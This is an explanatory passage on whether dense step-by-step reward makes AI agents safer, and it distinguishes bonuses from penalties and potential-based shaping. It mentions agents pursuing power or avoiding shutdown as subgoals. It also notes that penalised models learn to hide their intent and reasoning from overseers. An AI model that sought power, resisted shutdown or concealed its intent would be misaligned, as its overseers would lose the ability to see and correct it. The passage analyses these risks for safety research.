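Some people hold that dense feedback makes agents safer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that it is dangerous to reward an agent only for the outcome, because the agent is then free to reach it by any means. An agent told to gain subscribers for a blog may set itself the subgoal of writing good posts, but it may also choose one its designer would reject. Some subgoals, such as gaining power and avoiding shutdown, help with almost any goal. Feedback on each step would let the designer penalise such means as they appear, and would leave the agent less of the method to work out for itself.

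The opposing view is that each additional reward gives the agent something else it may come to pursue for its own sake. Turner's account of reinforcement suggests this, as does the finding that agents trained on more features pursue more goals. By Byrnes's argument about getting caught, feedback on visible steps may also teach the agent to conceal its behaviour. When OpenAI penalised language models' reasoning, the models hid their intent, which is some evidence for this.

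Much of the disagreement comes from using "dense" for two kinds of reward. A bonus for capturing the queen gives the agent a new target to pursue by any means, while a penalty for each illegal or deceptive move only restricts the means. The argument that dense rewards make agents safer is about penalties, and the argument against dense rewards is mostly about bonuses. A designer can use one without the other, although a penalty only discourages behavior the designer can detect.

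Potential-based shaping is dense, but it restricts nothing and adds no target to the optimal policy. On Turner's account, too, training should reinforce the capture no more than it would without shaping, as long as the learning method credits each move with all the rewards that follow it, including the later deduction that cancels the bonus. If the method credits only the next few rewards, training reinforces the capture much as it would with a plain bonus.
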